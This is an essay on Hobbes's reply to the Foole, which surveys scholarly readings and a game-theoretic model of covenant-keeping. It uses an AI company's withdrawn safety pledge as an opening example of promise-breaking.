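# Hobbes's reply to the Foole and AI developers who break safety promises

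## What did the Foole argue, and what did Hobbes answer?

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, his 1651 book of political philosophy, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes replies to the Foole (his spelling of "fool"), an imagined opponent who holds that it is reasonable for someone to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes answers that this is unreasonable, because someone who shows that he breaks agreements when it suits him loses the allies he needs to stay alive.

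Companies that build advanced AI models offer a present-day case of the dispute. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because, as one executive put it, unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Nine months later the company raised $81.3 billion in a record stock market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) put its value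 at around $1.5 trillion. If a company can drop a safety pledge and prosper, was Hobbes wrong?

The case does not fit his argument exactly. In its post on the new policy, Anthropic (2026) says that it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels whose requirements it doubted it could meet alone. By that account, it withdrew a promise before it was due to keep it, which may differ from breaking one. But Hobbes had to answer someone who gets out of an inconvenient promise and seems to suffer nothing for it, and his answer depends on conditions that we can check.

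### Covenants and the condition of war

Hobbes begins with people who have no government over them, a condition that later writers call the state of nature. In chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery* (quoted from the Standard Ebooks edition, in modern spelling), he makes two claims that his reply to the Foole later relies on. The first is that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or quicker than others, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, whether by a secret plot or "by confederacy with others", so nobody is strong enough to be safe alone. The second is that they are at war. Hobbes defines war as a period when everyone knows that the others are disposed to fight, even if they are not constantly fighting, much as bad weather is a run of days that tend to rain rather than a single shower. Since each person has grounds to fear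 attack, the most reasonable way to protect himself is to attack first and overpower whomever he can, which gives his neighbours grounds to fear him. People in this condition do not farm, build or trade, because they cannot expect to keep the proceeds, and their lives are "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

Hobbes thought this description was true of some places without government, of countries in civil war, and of relations between kings, who kept forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. He did not believe that the whole world had ever lived this way. The condition of war is thus a relation between parties who have no common power above them. Those parties need not be poor or primitive, since the subjects of these kings may be prosperous and at peace.

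Reason offers a way out through what Hobbes calls laws of nature. In chapter 14 (*Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts* in the Standard Ebooks edition), he defines a law of nature as a general rule, discovered by reason, that forbids a person to destroy his own life or to neglect the best means of preserving it. The first law is to seek peace. The second is to give up one's unlimited right to everything, provided that others do the same. People give up rights to one another by contract. A contract is a covenant when at least one party is to perform later and the other trusts him to do so. For example, a prisoner of war who goes free on a promise to send his ransom has made a covenant in which his captor has already done his part.

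Chapter 15 opens with the third law of nature, "that men perform their covenants made". Without this law, Hobbes says, covenants are empty words, everyone keeps a right to everything, and the war goes on. He then uses the law to define justice. Injustice is the failure to perform a covenant, and whatever is not unjust is just. Where people have made no covenant, nothing they do to each other can be unjust. Standard Ebooks' *Of Other Laws of Nature* has the chapter in modern spelling, and Toronto Metropolitan University's *Of Other Lawes of Nature* keeps the 1651 spelling.

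Hobbes doubts that a person's word alone will make him obey the third law when he would lose something by doing so. In chapter 14 he remarks that "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word", and he finds only two things in human nature that can strengthen it: fear of the consequences of breaking it, and pride in appearing not to need to break it. He thinks this pride is too rare to rely on, especially among people who pursue wealth, command or pleasure. That leaves fear, either of God or of the people whom the promise-breaker wrongs.

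*Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation* (Kiesselbach 2010) traces a change in Hobbes's view of contracts. In *The Elements of Law* and *De Cive*, Hobbes held that a person who truly wills a contract physically determines himself to carry it out, so the only difficulty was getting people to will it sincerely. By the time of *Leviathan*, he had accepted that someone can agree in earnest and break the agreement later. He had also defined the laws of nature as conclusions about what serves our own preservation. Kiesselbach points out that, together, these two positions make breaking a covenant wrong because it is imprudent. A breach that benefits the person who commits it is then a serious problem for the theory, and Hobbes has the Foole raise it.

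### The Foole's claim

The Foole's name comes from the Bible. Springborg (2010) observes in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King* that Hobbes is paraphrasing the psalm in which the fool says in his heart that there is no God. Hobbes's Foole says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice, "and sometimes also with ...". Kinch Hoekstra, another Hobbes scholar, uses that phrase to distinguish a silent Foole from one who announces his opinion.

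The Foole argues that because each person is in charge of his own preservation and contentment, there can be no reason for him not to do whatever he thinks will serve them. This includes making or not making covenants, and keeping or breaking them. The Foole concludes that it is not against reason to break a covenant when doing so is to one's benefit.

The Foole agrees that covenants exist, that people sometimes keep them and sometimes break them, and that "injustice" is a proper name for breaking them. But he asks whether injustice, leaving aside the fear of God, might sometimes agree with the reason that directs each person to his own good. He is a harder opponent than someone who merely sneers at morality, because his premises are very nearly Hobbes's own. Hobbes had written in chapter 14 that the object of everyone's voluntary acts is some good to himself, and the Foole repeats this almost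 word for word. Given what Hobbes has said about reason and the laws of nature, he cannot answer that injustice is wrong whether or not it benefits the person who commits it, and has to show that it does not.

The Foole says that breaking a covenant is most plainly reasonable when the benefit is so large that the breaker can afterwards ignore not only other people's insults "but also the power of other men". Unlike an ordinary cheat, he doesn't have to worry about what his victims and neighbours will do to him, because cheating has made him too strong to punish.

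His examples are all of this kind. He first asks whether it would be against reason to take the kingdom of God by unjust violence, if that were possible and no harm could come to the person who took it. The second example comes from pagan religion. People who believed that Jupiter overthrew his father Saturn also believed that Jupiter punished injustice. The third comes from English law. The jurist Edward Coke had written that if the rightful heir to the crown is convicted of treason, the crown still passes to him, and the conviction immediately becomes void. Hobbes says a reader will readily infer from such cases that an heir who kills the reigning king, even his own father, has not acted against reason, whether or not one calls the act unjust.

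For both Jupiter and the heir, success removes the judge. Jupiter takes over the office of punishing wrongdoers, and the heir becomes the source of the law that would have condemned him, so nobody is left with the standing or the strength to punish either of them. Hobbes calls this reasoning "specious" and false, and complains that because of it "successful wickedness hath obtained the name of virtue".

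### Which promises are in dispute

Before he answers, Hobbes narrows the question. He excludes mutual promises where neither side has any security that the other will perform, as when there is no government over them both. Such promises, he says, are not covenants at all. In chapter 14 he had explained why. The party who goes first has no assurance that the other will follow, and so "does but betray himself to his enemy". A person who holds back because he reasonably suspects that the other side will not perform has a defence that has nothing to do with the Foole. (The complaint that one's competitors are not holding back sounds closer to this defence than to the Foole's doctrine, though whether it succeeds depends on what the parties promised and to whom.)

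Two cases remain. In one, the other party has already performed. In the other, there is a power that can compel performance.

Where such a power exists, punishment gives people most of their reason to keep covenants. Earlier in the chapter, Hobbes says the state must threaten a penalty greater than the benefit people expect from breaking them. Where it does, the Foole has nothing to gain by ordinary cheating. The case without such a power is harder. Suppose a captor has released his prisoner, and the prisoner is safely home, where no court can make him pay the ransom. He already has everything the covenant was going to give him, so paying looks like pure loss. Hobbes has to show why he should still pay, without relying on state punishment.

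A few lines before the Foole appears, Hobbes says that covenants become valid only once there is a civil power sufficient to compel people to keep them, so the released prisoner seems to have no valid covenant to break. But in chapter 14 he says outright that prisoners of war whom their captors trust to pay a ransom are obliged to pay it, even in the condition of mere nature. The two passages are consistent if covenants are void because of the fear that the other party will not perform. Once one party has performed, the other can no longer use that fear as an excuse.

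### The reply in steps

Hobbes offers two considerations, and packs a good deal into the second. According to *Hobbes’ Reply to the fool*, the arguments "are not clear", and the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton have each tried to reconstruct them. Kept close to the wording, the premises are these:

1. Whether an act is reasonable depends on what the agent could foresee and reckon on when he did it. If it tended to his destruction, a lucky accident that he could not have expected does not make it reasonable afterwards.
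2. In the condition of war, nobody can hope to protect himself by his own strength or cleverness. He needs confederates, people who have united with him for peace and defence.
3. Every member of a confederation expects the same defence from it as every other member, so each depends on the rest to keep their word.
4. A person who breaks his covenant declares by doing so that he thinks such a breach reasonable.
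5. A confederation can take in such a person, or keep him once he is in, only by mistake.
6. He cannot reasonably rely on other people's mistakes for his security.

The breach is therefore against reason because, as far as the breaker can tell, it tends to lead to his destruction. He dies if the others leave him out or expel him, and he survives only if they mistakenly let him stay, which he had no good reason to expect.

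Under the first premise, whether an act was reasonable depends on what the person could know beforehand, not on how it turned out. A man who drinks from a bottle marked as poison, and finds that somebody had rinsed it and filled it with wine, was lucky but not sensible. Likewise, the breaker's success does not show that a breach was reasonable. But a breach that was a good bet on everything the breaker could know was still reasonable if it went badly. So the first premise does not by itself count against the Foole, and Hobbes needs the others to show that breaking the promise is a bad bet.

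Premise 4 is the least obvious. Hobbes writes that a man who breaks his covenant "consequently declareth" that he thinks he may with reason do so, as if he announced this view by breaking it. Hobbes's theory of action partly supports this claim. If people always aim at what seems good to them, then a deliberate breach shows that the breaker judged it to be for his good, and others can infer that he would judge the same way again. Hobbes does not draw this inference from every lapse. Later in chapter 15, he says that a righteous man keeps that title despite one or a few unjust actions "that proceed from sudden passion" or from a mistake about things or persons, so the dangerous partner is someone who breaks his word as a matter of policy.

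Premise 5 concerns how other people treat the breaker. Hobbes says that those who do nothing towards his destruction spare him "only out of ignorance of what is good for themselves". Hobbes does not allow that they might know what the breaker did, weigh it against his usefulness, and sensibly decide to keep him. His claim is somewhat plausible in the condition of war, where a confederate who deserts at the wrong moment may get the others killed, and hardly anything he contributes in quiet times could make up for that. It becomes less plausible as the stakes fall. If a merchant pays late, for example, his suppliers may rationally go on selling to him at a higher price.

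Hobbes raises the threat of exclusion again a few paragraphs later, under the fifth law of nature, which says that everyone should try to fit in with the rest. He compares people in society to stones for a building. Builders throw away a stone that is too irregular to fit and too hard to trim. Likewise, a man who clings to things he does not need, when others do need them, is "to be left, or cast out of society", nearly the same words Hobbes uses about the covenant-breaker. He seems to have thought of exclusion as the natural penalty for anyone whom others find too troublesome to live with.

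Hobbes's first statement of his answer is too weak to refute the Foole. The question, he writes, is whether it is against reason for the remaining party to perform, "And I say it is not against reason." The Foole could agree. He held that breaking a covenant is not against reason when it benefits the breaker, and both statements would be true if reason permitted either course. Hobbes must therefore show that breaking is against reason. The numbered argument concludes that it is, because the breaker acts "against the reason of his preservation", and justice is a rule of reason that forbids us to do anything destructive to our life.

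### Taking a crown by force

None of this answers the Foole's special case, because a man who has made himself king may have all the confederates he wants, including some who joined him because he won. Hobbes therefore gives a separate answer. He dismisses the example about the kingdom of God as frivolous, since the only conceivable way to gain heaven is by keeping covenants. He makes two objections to the example of winning sovereignty by rebellion.

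Hobbes's first reason against rebellion applies the rule about foresight. Rebellions sometimes succeed, but a rebel should reasonably expect to fail. His second reason is that a rebel who takes the throne teaches others to take it from him in the same way, which makes his hold on it less secure.

Neither objection relies on exclusion. The first depends on the odds, which vary between attempts. A palace heir with a loyal guard and a sick father may have much better prospects than a provincial rebel, and Hobbes gives no separate reason why the heir's attempt must be a bad bet. The second objection is stronger because it applies to winners too, but it shows only that a stolen crown is less safe than an inherited one. An ambitious man might accept that and still prefer a stolen crown to none. Hobbes's arguments against someone who can really expect to become too powerful to punish, one about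 probability and one about precedent, are both less rigorous than his argument about confederates.

### What has to be true for the reply to work

The main argument, the one about exclusion, holds where four conditions hold.

1. **The breach is known.** Nobody shuts out a man whom they believe to be honest. Hobbes gets this condition cheaply by treating the breach as a declaration, but a secret breach declares nothing, and Kiesselbach thinks Hobbes himself noticed while writing *Leviathan* that his argument reaches only breakers whom the public can identify. A company that publishes its revised policy, as Anthropic did, meets the condition at once.

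2. **Partners respond by refusing to deal.** It is not enough that they disapprove. They must turn the breaker away or expel him, and Hobbes assumes that they will do so whenever they understand their own interests. If they gain more from keeping him than they risk, or if the promise he broke was one they never cared about, they may know everything and carry on as before.

3. **The breaker needs them.** In the state of nature the rough equality of chapter 13 guarantees this, because no individual can hold out against several others acting together. The Foole's special case is that of a man who has ceased to need anyone's goodwill. Short of that, someone who can replace the partners he loses with others who are equally good has lost little.

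4. **He cannot count on their mistakes.** Hobbes treats the errors that let a breaker survive as accidents, like the wine in the poison bottle. That is fair if they are rare or unpredictable. If people overlook broken promises regularly, in a way that an observant person could see in advance, then the breaker can foresee his own survival, and by the first premise of the reply his breach may have been reasonable.

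## How do scholars read the reply, and where do they think it fails?

Most commentators think the Foole can easily escape Hobbes's reply by breaking his covenants only when nobody will find out. Zaitchik (1982) called the problems with the reply "so astoundingly obvious" that one must wonder how Hobbes dared to give it. *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"* (Robson 2015) describes this as a fairly common view among scholars.

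In Kavka's more careful version of the objection, reason favours an offensive violation when the gain is large enough and the chance of discovery and punishment is small enough. An offensive violation breaks a covenant that the other party has kept or will probably keep. A defensive violation is a failure to perform because one expects the other party not to perform. Hobbes accepts some defensive violations, so his quarrel with the Foole is about offensive ones. The objection does not require perfect secrecy. If the loss of all one's allies is a hundred times as large as the gain from the breach, the breach is still worth the risk when the chance of discovery is below one in a hundred.

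Scholars who want to rescue Hobbes have either supplied him with further premises or argued that he was trying to prove something more modest.

### Losing future partners

On the simplest reading, the Foole's mistake is to treat each covenant as though it were his last. He will want to make more covenants, and people who know that he cheated will refuse to make them with him. Hampton, in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), and Kavka, in a book published the same year, developed this reading using game theory. Zenzinger, in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, explains it as a change in what the Foole prefers. He prefers to cheat when he looks only at the covenant in front of him, but once he also considers how cheating will affect his chances of finding confederates, he prefers to keep it out of self-interest.

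The text supports this reading well, since Hobbes's argument about confederations depends on how other people will treat someone known to have broken a covenant. Vanderschraaf (2007), in *Covenants and reputations*, finds the same argument in the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who wrote that anyone who makes a promise subjects himself to "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails to keep it.

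The penalty works, however, only if other people can tell offensive violations from defensive ones. Vanderschraaf points out that someone who refuses to perform to punish a cheat can look just like a cheat himself. A Foole can exploit this by claiming that he expected the other side to default, and if his neighbours believe him, he keeps his gains and his allies.

The reading also assumes that the Foole has a future that cheating could harm. Robson imagines a man who expects to live only three more months. He can cheat on a contract without anyone finding out, he has no other way to get the money, and he wants to spend it on something that matters a great deal to him. No future partner can punish him, and Robson thinks cheating is reasonable for him, on the face of it.

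### If the reply works, why have a sovereign?

If the fear of losing partners is enough to make people keep their covenants without a government, however, Hobbes has a different problem. He wanted to show that people need a sovereign, a ruler with the power to compel them, but it is unclear why they would need one if they can already rely on one another's promises. Vanderschraaf credits this objection to both Hampton and Kavka and thinks it correct. Zenzinger, who refers his readers to Hampton on the point, describes the awkward account of human nature that Hobbes seems to require, in which people are irrational enough to end up at war and need a sovereign, yet rational enough to agree to set one up.

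Haji (1989), in *The "inescapable" prisoner's dilemma*, reports that Hampton thought each person would serve his own interests by submitting to a sovereign, and that setting one up does not involve a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat. Haji disagrees with Hampton. He thinks that people who cannot keep ordinary covenants would have the same trouble creating a sovereign. He adds that even a successful sovereign would not reconcile duty with self-interest, because covenants that the sovereign enforces no longer require anyone to act against his interests. The Foole can accept all of this, since he never recommended breaking a covenant when doing so is against one's interests.

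The need for a sovereign can be defended on grounds other than covenants. Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, argues that competition for goods that people cannot share and the fear of attack, rather than broken promises, cause war in the state of nature. People would therefore want a government even if they kept every covenant they made. Eggers also expects them to make very few covenants in the state of nature, since most would doubt the other party's integrity.

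This meets the objection but somewhat weakens Hobbes's reply. Eggers also expects that people who do perform first will often be betrayed and will learn to stop doing so. If so, many people in the state of nature already behave as the Foole recommends. A confederation of such people can hardly offer the reliable protection that is supposed to make expulsion frightening.

A better way to keep both the reply and the sovereign, I would suggest on Hobbes's behalf, is to limit where exclusion works.

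Vanderschraaf concludes that the warnings of Hobbes and Hume are compelling only in a community organised well enough that everyone knows who has cheated and knows that the others know it. A band of confederates may meet that condition even if a nation of strangers does not. Kavka noticed that Hobbes threatens the promise-breaker with the loss of a whole society rather than separate refusals by individuals, which suggests that Hobbes did not expect separate refusals to be enough.

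### Kavka's rule

Kavka also thought the Foole goes wrong earlier, when he decides to consider his covenants one at a time. As Kiesselbach summarises the argument, Hobbesian people choose rules of action rather than single acts, and when a disaster is possible, they should avoid it instead of calculating their interests in the usual way. Kavka returned to the idea in a 1995 article on the dispute.

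A person who decides case by case whether he can get away with a breach will sometimes judge wrongly, especially if he is optimistic about his own chances. A mistake may get him killed, so he cannot count on making up for it later. Even if each breach carries only an independent one per cent chance of discovery, someone who commits a hundred of them has about a 63 per cent chance of being discovered at least once. A person who knows this does better to adopt a rule of never committing offensive violations, and to stop looking for exceptions.

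Much in Hobbes's text supports Kavka. Hobbes calls the laws of nature general rules, he judges an act by what the agent could foresee, and the loss he warns of is destruction. The philosopher Stephen Darwall, whom Kiesselbach also discusses, makes the related argument that parties in the state of nature face uncertainty rather than risk, meaning they cannot put reliable odds on what will happen to them.

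The rule is harder to defend where a breach is plainly safe. The dying man in Robson's example plans only one breach, and he will not live long enough for much to go wrong. Kavka considered cases where the gain is vast and the breaker is nearly certain to escape, which he called "platinum opportunities". He thought them too rare to justify an exception to the rule. Someone who watches for them will be tempted to see them where they don't exist, and will give up the satisfaction of being genuinely moral. These are good reasons not to go through life looking for safe breaches, but they give the dying man, who has already found one, no reason to pass it up. Kavka's argument makes keeping covenants prudent in nearly every case, but Hobbes needed it to be prudent in all of them.

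Lovett (2019), in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, suggests a reading that might close the gap. He takes the reply to claim, without fully working it out, that it is sometimes prudent to prevent oneself from being fully prudent later. Someone who has made himself unable to cheat will keep his covenant even when cheating is safe, and he may have had good reason to bind himself this way if others would not otherwise deal with him. But Hobbes does not explain how a released prisoner, with no government to bind him, could bind himself.

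### Gauthier on being trustworthy

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which Zenzinger discusses at length, the philosopher David Gauthier complains that Hobbes ties reason too closely to the benefit of each act. Gauthier thinks that a person can acquire a disposition to keep covenants. He argues that Hobbes should have said it is rational to keep a covenant even when keeping it is not in one's interest, provided that being disposed to keep covenants is. "But this he never says," Gauthier writes, and so the Foole's objection remains unanswered.

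Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer does whatever benefits him most on each occasion. A constrained maximizer keeps agreements with people he expects to keep theirs, even when he could gain by cheating them, and does not cooperate with anyone else. Each person does best by cheating a partner who cooperates. Mutual cooperation is second best, no cooperation is third, and being cheated is worst. The straightforward maximizer seems to have the advantage, since he cheats people who trust him and protects himself against everyone else.

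But this assumes that other people will treat him the same way whatever his disposition. If constrained maximizers can see what he is like, they will refuse to cooperate with him, and he will never get the chance to cheat them. They will still cooperate with one another, so they do better than he does when they meet people like themselves and no worse when they meet people like him.

Real people cannot see each other's dispositions this clearly, so Gauthier has to assume that dispositions are only "translucent", meaning that others can partly detect them. The result then depends on how often honest people recognise one another and how often they mistake a cheat for one of themselves. A skilled hypocrite among trusting people may still do very well.

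Zenzinger raises another difficulty, taken from the philosopher Richmond Campbell. Suppose people can see each other's dispositions perfectly but can also change their own. A man could be sincerely disposed to keep his word while making an agreement, then change once the other party has done its part. Anyone who foresaw this would not trust him. Zenzinger concludes that Gauthier must show that it is rational to give up the ability to change one's disposition, and finds no explicit argument for this in the book.

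Hobbes may have been closer to Gauthier's view than Gauthier allows. Corsa (2011), in *Thomas Hobbes' Response to the Fool*, defends David Boonin-Vail's reading that confederates expel a man for the unjust disposition his breach reveals, rather than for the breach itself. In *De Cive*, Hobbes compares a troublesome man to an ill-fitting stone and says the trouble lies in "the harshness of his dispositions". The builders in *Leviathan* keep a stone that they can easily trim, so someone who breaks a covenant but can readily mend his ways might be allowed to stay. Corsa adds that every deliberate breach risks strengthening a habit of injustice, which other people will probably notice eventually.

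Corsa also relies on the passage in which Hobbes contrasts the just man with someone whose will follows "the apparent benefit of what he is to do", a description that fits the Foole well. Kiesselbach, however, treats the passage as a slip. If a just man acts from something other than expected benefit, there seems to be a reason for justice besides prudence, which Hobbes's official theory does not allow. The passage is good evidence that Hobbes cared about character, but it does not supply the argument Gauthier found missing, which would show that a self-interested person should acquire a just character and then act on it even at a loss.

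### The explicit Foole and the silent Foole

In *Hobbes and the Foole*, Hoekstra (1997) argues that Hobbes was answering the explicit Foole, who announces his opinion, rather than the silent one. As Springborg explains, Hoekstra also includes a flagrant Foole, whose injustice is so blatant that it amounts to announcing his opinion. He does the most damage when he holds power, because his example encourages others to break their contracts.

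Hobbes's wording favours this reading. He begins with someone who "declares he thinks it reason to deceive those that help him", and only later treats a breach as a declaration. On Hoekstra's interpretation, as Kiesselbach describes it, Hobbes can admit that societies sometimes let covenant-breakers in by mistake, and insists only that it is never a good idea to rely on the mistake. This makes his argument much easier to defend, but it concedes a great deal to the silent Foole. According to Robson, Hoekstra's Hobbes holds that a person should follow his interests where they really do conflict with his covenants.

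Peter Hayes objected in a 1999 response to Hoekstra that "the only fool worth arguing against is the silent one". Robson agrees, arguing that announcing a willingness to cheat is so obviously imprudent that hardly anyone needs an argument against it. If Hobbes could show that secret cheating is irrational, it would follow even more strongly that open cheating is too. Springborg objects on textual grounds that Hobbes mentions the Foole's tongue only second, and only as something he "sometimes" uses.

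Hayes may be right about which Foole is more interesting, but that doesn't show that Hobbes refuted that Foole. The reply clearly applies to the explicit Foole, who tells his confederates what to expect. It also applies to the flagrant Foole if his confederates draw the same conclusion from his actions, and to a silent Foole once they catch him, provided they take his breach to show what he will do next time. Hobbes can say only that a silent Foole whom nobody catches is taking a risk, which brings back Kavka's objection about small risks and large gains.

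Robson tries to answer this last Foole by describing how secret cheating affects the cheat. The early breaches bring intense guilt, and later ones add to it. If the Foole becomes numb to guilt, he is likely to cheat more often, which makes him more likely to get caught. He may also come to think others are as untrustworthy as he is, and find it intolerable to live among them. How far this extends Hobbes's reply depends on the Foole's conscience. Someone who sincerely believes there is no such thing as justice may not feel very guilty about injustice, and a man who cheats once may never become numb. Robson claims only that his argument applies to more people than Hobbes's does.

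### Did Hobbes believe his own answer?

Kiesselbach thinks attempts to repair the reply overlook evidence that Hobbes was dissatisfied with it. In the 1668 Latin edition of *Leviathan*, Hobbes shortened the reply and removed the lines about the covenant-breaker declaring his opinion. Kiesselbach takes the cut as a sign that Hobbes knew the reply didn't deal with breakers who go unidentified and preferred not to draw attention to the problem. He also finds it remarkable that Hobbes never asks what happens if the covenant-breaker is safe.

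Hoekstra noticed the same cut and took it to be a slight modification of Hobbes's modest claim. But if the point of the reply was that one should not declare oneself a Foole, it is odd that Hobbes took out the declaration. The cut does not settle the matter, since Hobbes might have removed the lines simply because they misled readers into thinking that he was discussing only people who break their covenants openly. Hobbes put no new argument in their place, which gives some support to Kiesselbach's explanation.

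Kiesselbach also points to Hobbes's late *Dialogue* on the common law, where reason looks more like impartiality than self-interested calculation, and where Hobbes complains that most people are "so partial to themselves". He takes this as a sign that Hobbes was looking for a new foundation after failing to refute the Foole. The *Dialogue* is weaker evidence than the revised reply, because Hobbes may have changed his emphasis for other reasons, including political ones.

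*Reason and Justice* puts the problem in Hobbes's theory rather than in his private doubts.

That article, *Reason and Justice* (2023), argues that the reply is vague because Hobbes never resolves a tension between what the political philosopher John Rawls called the rational and the reasonable. A rational person pursues his own ends effectively, while a reasonable person will live by fair terms if others do too. Hobbes tells the Foole that justice is rational, but the just man he admires, who scorns to owe his contentment to a broken promise, sounds reasonable in Rawls's sense. The article argues that this tension has led commentators to contradictory interpretations. Kavka and Gauthier, for instance, look for a way to make justice serve self-interest, whereas A. P. Martinich, as Kiesselbach reports, thinks that Hobbes's laws oblige us because God commands them.

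Springborg doubts that the Foole is an ordinary cheat. She points out that in the Latin *Leviathan* he is an *insipiens*, a madman, and that medieval psalters often showed the fool of the psalm as a tyrant or rebel king in league with the devil. She does not claim that Hobbes knew these pictures, but her reading fits Hobbes's examples of people who seize a crown.

These scholars disagree, but they give little reason to doubt that the reply has force against someone who openly breaks his covenant and still needs the people who saw him do it. A usurper may break his covenant just as openly, but if he wins, he can command the help that an ordinary covenant-breaker has to ask for.

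## When can the threat of exclusion alone make promise-keeping pay?

An ordinary covenant-breaker, who still needs other people, has to weigh what he gains today against the covenants he may lose later. Whether he comes out ahead depends on the size of the gain, the chance that his breach leads others to shun him, and how many dealings he has left. Vanderschraaf modeled how these factors trade off as a game, which supports Hobbes under some conditions and the Foole under others.

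### The Covenant Game

In the Covenant Game, two people meet, and each can perform (make a covenant and keep it), double-cross (make a covenant and break it), or boycott (refuse to make a covenant). The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Other performs | Other double-crosses | Other boycotts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs | 1, 1 | −l, 1 + g | 0, 0 |
| Double-crosses | 1 + g, −l | −c, −c | 0, 0 |
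| Boycotts | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Here g is the extra gain from cheating someone who performs, l is the victim's loss, and c is each side's loss when both cheat. Being the only one cheated is worse than cheating each other, so l is larger than c. A person who works alone gets zero, and if either side refuses to work with the other, both get zero.

Without the boycott, this would be an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Vanderschraaf adds the boycott because Hobbes and Hume both warn that people will shun a covenant-breaker, and neither says that people will try to cheat him back. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the only way to punish a cheat is to cheat him back, so people who keep changing partners may have trouble telling punishers from cheats. In the Covenant Game, people punish by staying away, so anyone who sees a double-cross knows it was an offence.

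If two people meet only once, the Foole's reasoning ruins the deal for both. Double-crossing never leaves a person worse off than performing and sometimes leaves them better off, so neither expects the other to perform. The best response to someone who won't perform is to boycott the deal, provided that mutual cheating is worse than working alone. Both therefore work alone and get 0, when they could have had 1 each by performing.

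The result can change if members of a community continue to meet, with different partners from round to round. Suppose they all keep their promises to anyone who is innocent and boycott anyone who is guilty. A person who double-crosses an innocent partner becomes guilty and stays guilty. Vanderschraaf calls this strategy Humean because he thinks Hume described the threat of exclusion more clearly than Hobbes did.

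### How much future a breaker must have to lose

Whether this threat deters a Foole depends on his discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts for him now. *The Invisible Foole* (Vanderschraaf 2009) defines it as the probability a person assigns to another round following the current one. It can also represent impatience, in which case someone with a discount factor of 0.9 values a payoff in the next round at nine-tenths of the same payoff today.

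Let q be the probability that a breach comes to light. If it does, everyone learns of it at once and boycotts the breaker from then on. If it does not, everyone carries on as before, including the victim, who might look guilty himself if he started a boycott on his own. Suppose also that the breaker meets a partner in every round. By double-crossing, he gains g today. With probability q, he loses a payoff of 1 in every later round. If d is his discount factor, all those later rounds together are worth d/(1 − d) to him today. Performing is therefore at least as good as double-crossing when q × d/(1 − d) is at least g, which is the same as:

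d ≥ g/(g + q)

This threshold also covers a Foole who plans to cheat in every round until someone exposes him, because each time he escapes detection he faces the same choice again.

If a breach doubles the payoff from a covenant (g = 1) and everyone is certain to discover it (q = 1), the discount factor must be at least 1/2. If the gain stays the same but the chance of discovery falls to one in five (q = 0.2), the minimum rises to 1/1.2, or about 0.83. If the gain is also four times as large (g = 4), the minimum is 4/4.2, or about 0.95.

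These thresholds can also be expressed as numbers of future covenants. If d is the chance of another round, a person expects d/(1 − d) further rounds, and this number must be at least g/q. In the three cases, a Foole has reason to keep his word if he expects at least one, five, or twenty more covenants, respectively. If a breach is one-fifth as likely to be discovered, or brings five times the gain, deterring it takes five times as many expected covenants. As q approaches zero, the required number grows without limit.

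People who rarely find partners are harder to deter, and Vanderschraaf's general formula accounts for this. With g = 1 and certain exposure, a discount factor of 0.75 is enough to keep someone honest if he finds a partner in half the rounds, compared with 0.5 if he finds one in every round.

An outcast in the game gets 0 a round, while Hobbes's outcast dies. If we suppose instead that an outcast gets −9 a round, the loss from exclusion is ten times as large, and the threshold in the hardest of the three cases falls from 0.95 to 0.67. So the reply to the Foole is strongest where nobody survives alone, as in the condition of war.

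If people may know of a breach and not mind it, q must be the chance that the breach sets off a boycott. That chance can be much lower than the chance that people hear about the breach.

### Shunning the people who deal with a breaker

People may be tempted to make a covenant with an outcast, because boycotting him yields 0 while a covenant that both parties keep is worth 1. Under the Humean strategy, anyone who makes a covenant with a guilty party becomes guilty too, whether he keeps it or not. Vanderschraaf says that this gives people a stronger reason to forgo the gain from a covenant and punish someone who never harmed them. He adds the rule himself, since neither Hobbes nor Hume considers what should happen to an honest person who deals with a cheat.

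Without the rule, the threat weakens quickly. If half the community ignores the boycott and continues to make and keep covenants with the outcast, he loses only half of his future income, and the threshold in the easiest case above (g = 1 and q = 1) rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If nine people in ten ignore it, the threshold rises to 0.91, and the Foole must expect ten more rounds before keeping his covenants is better for him than breaking them, even though everyone knows what he did.

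A breaker may also be able to pay people to stay with him. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of the game theory, describes a model of informal lending by the economist Dean Karlan and colleagues in which borrowers do this. Suppose a borrower would gain 10 by defaulting, and he values his relationship with the lender at 2 and with a friend at 12. He will repay if defaulting means losing both. But if the friend would join the boycott only to protect his own relationship with the lender, which is worth 3 to him, the borrower can pay him 3 to make up for losing it and still gain 5 overall. Contagious guilt deters the friend only if he values the lender's goodwill more than the borrower can afford to pay. Karlan and colleagues tested the model on survey data from two shantytowns in Lima and found some support for it.

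Vanderschraaf points out that if guilt is contagious and people make mistakes with any positive probability, then sooner or later everyone will be guilty and nobody will deal with anybody. Real communities presumably forgive, and game theorists have looked for forgiving strategies that still deter. In one proposed by the economist Robert Sugden, an offender regains his innocence by doing his part a set number of times after his offence. To follow this strategy, people need to know both that he offended and when. Forgiveness may help them find out. According to Wolitzky, Nageeb Ali and David Miller found that people can have good reason to report truthfully on one another's standing when ostracism is temporary, but not when it is permanent.

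### Rational people who put up with a cheat

The Covenant Game gives good reason to doubt Hobbes's view that a confederation would keep a known covenant-breaker only by mistake. The Humean strategy is an equilibrium when the discount factor is high enough, so nobody then gains by abandoning it while everyone else follows it. But the game has many other equilibria. In one, everybody boycotts everybody forever. In others, some people double-cross now and then, and the rest know about it and deal with them anyway.

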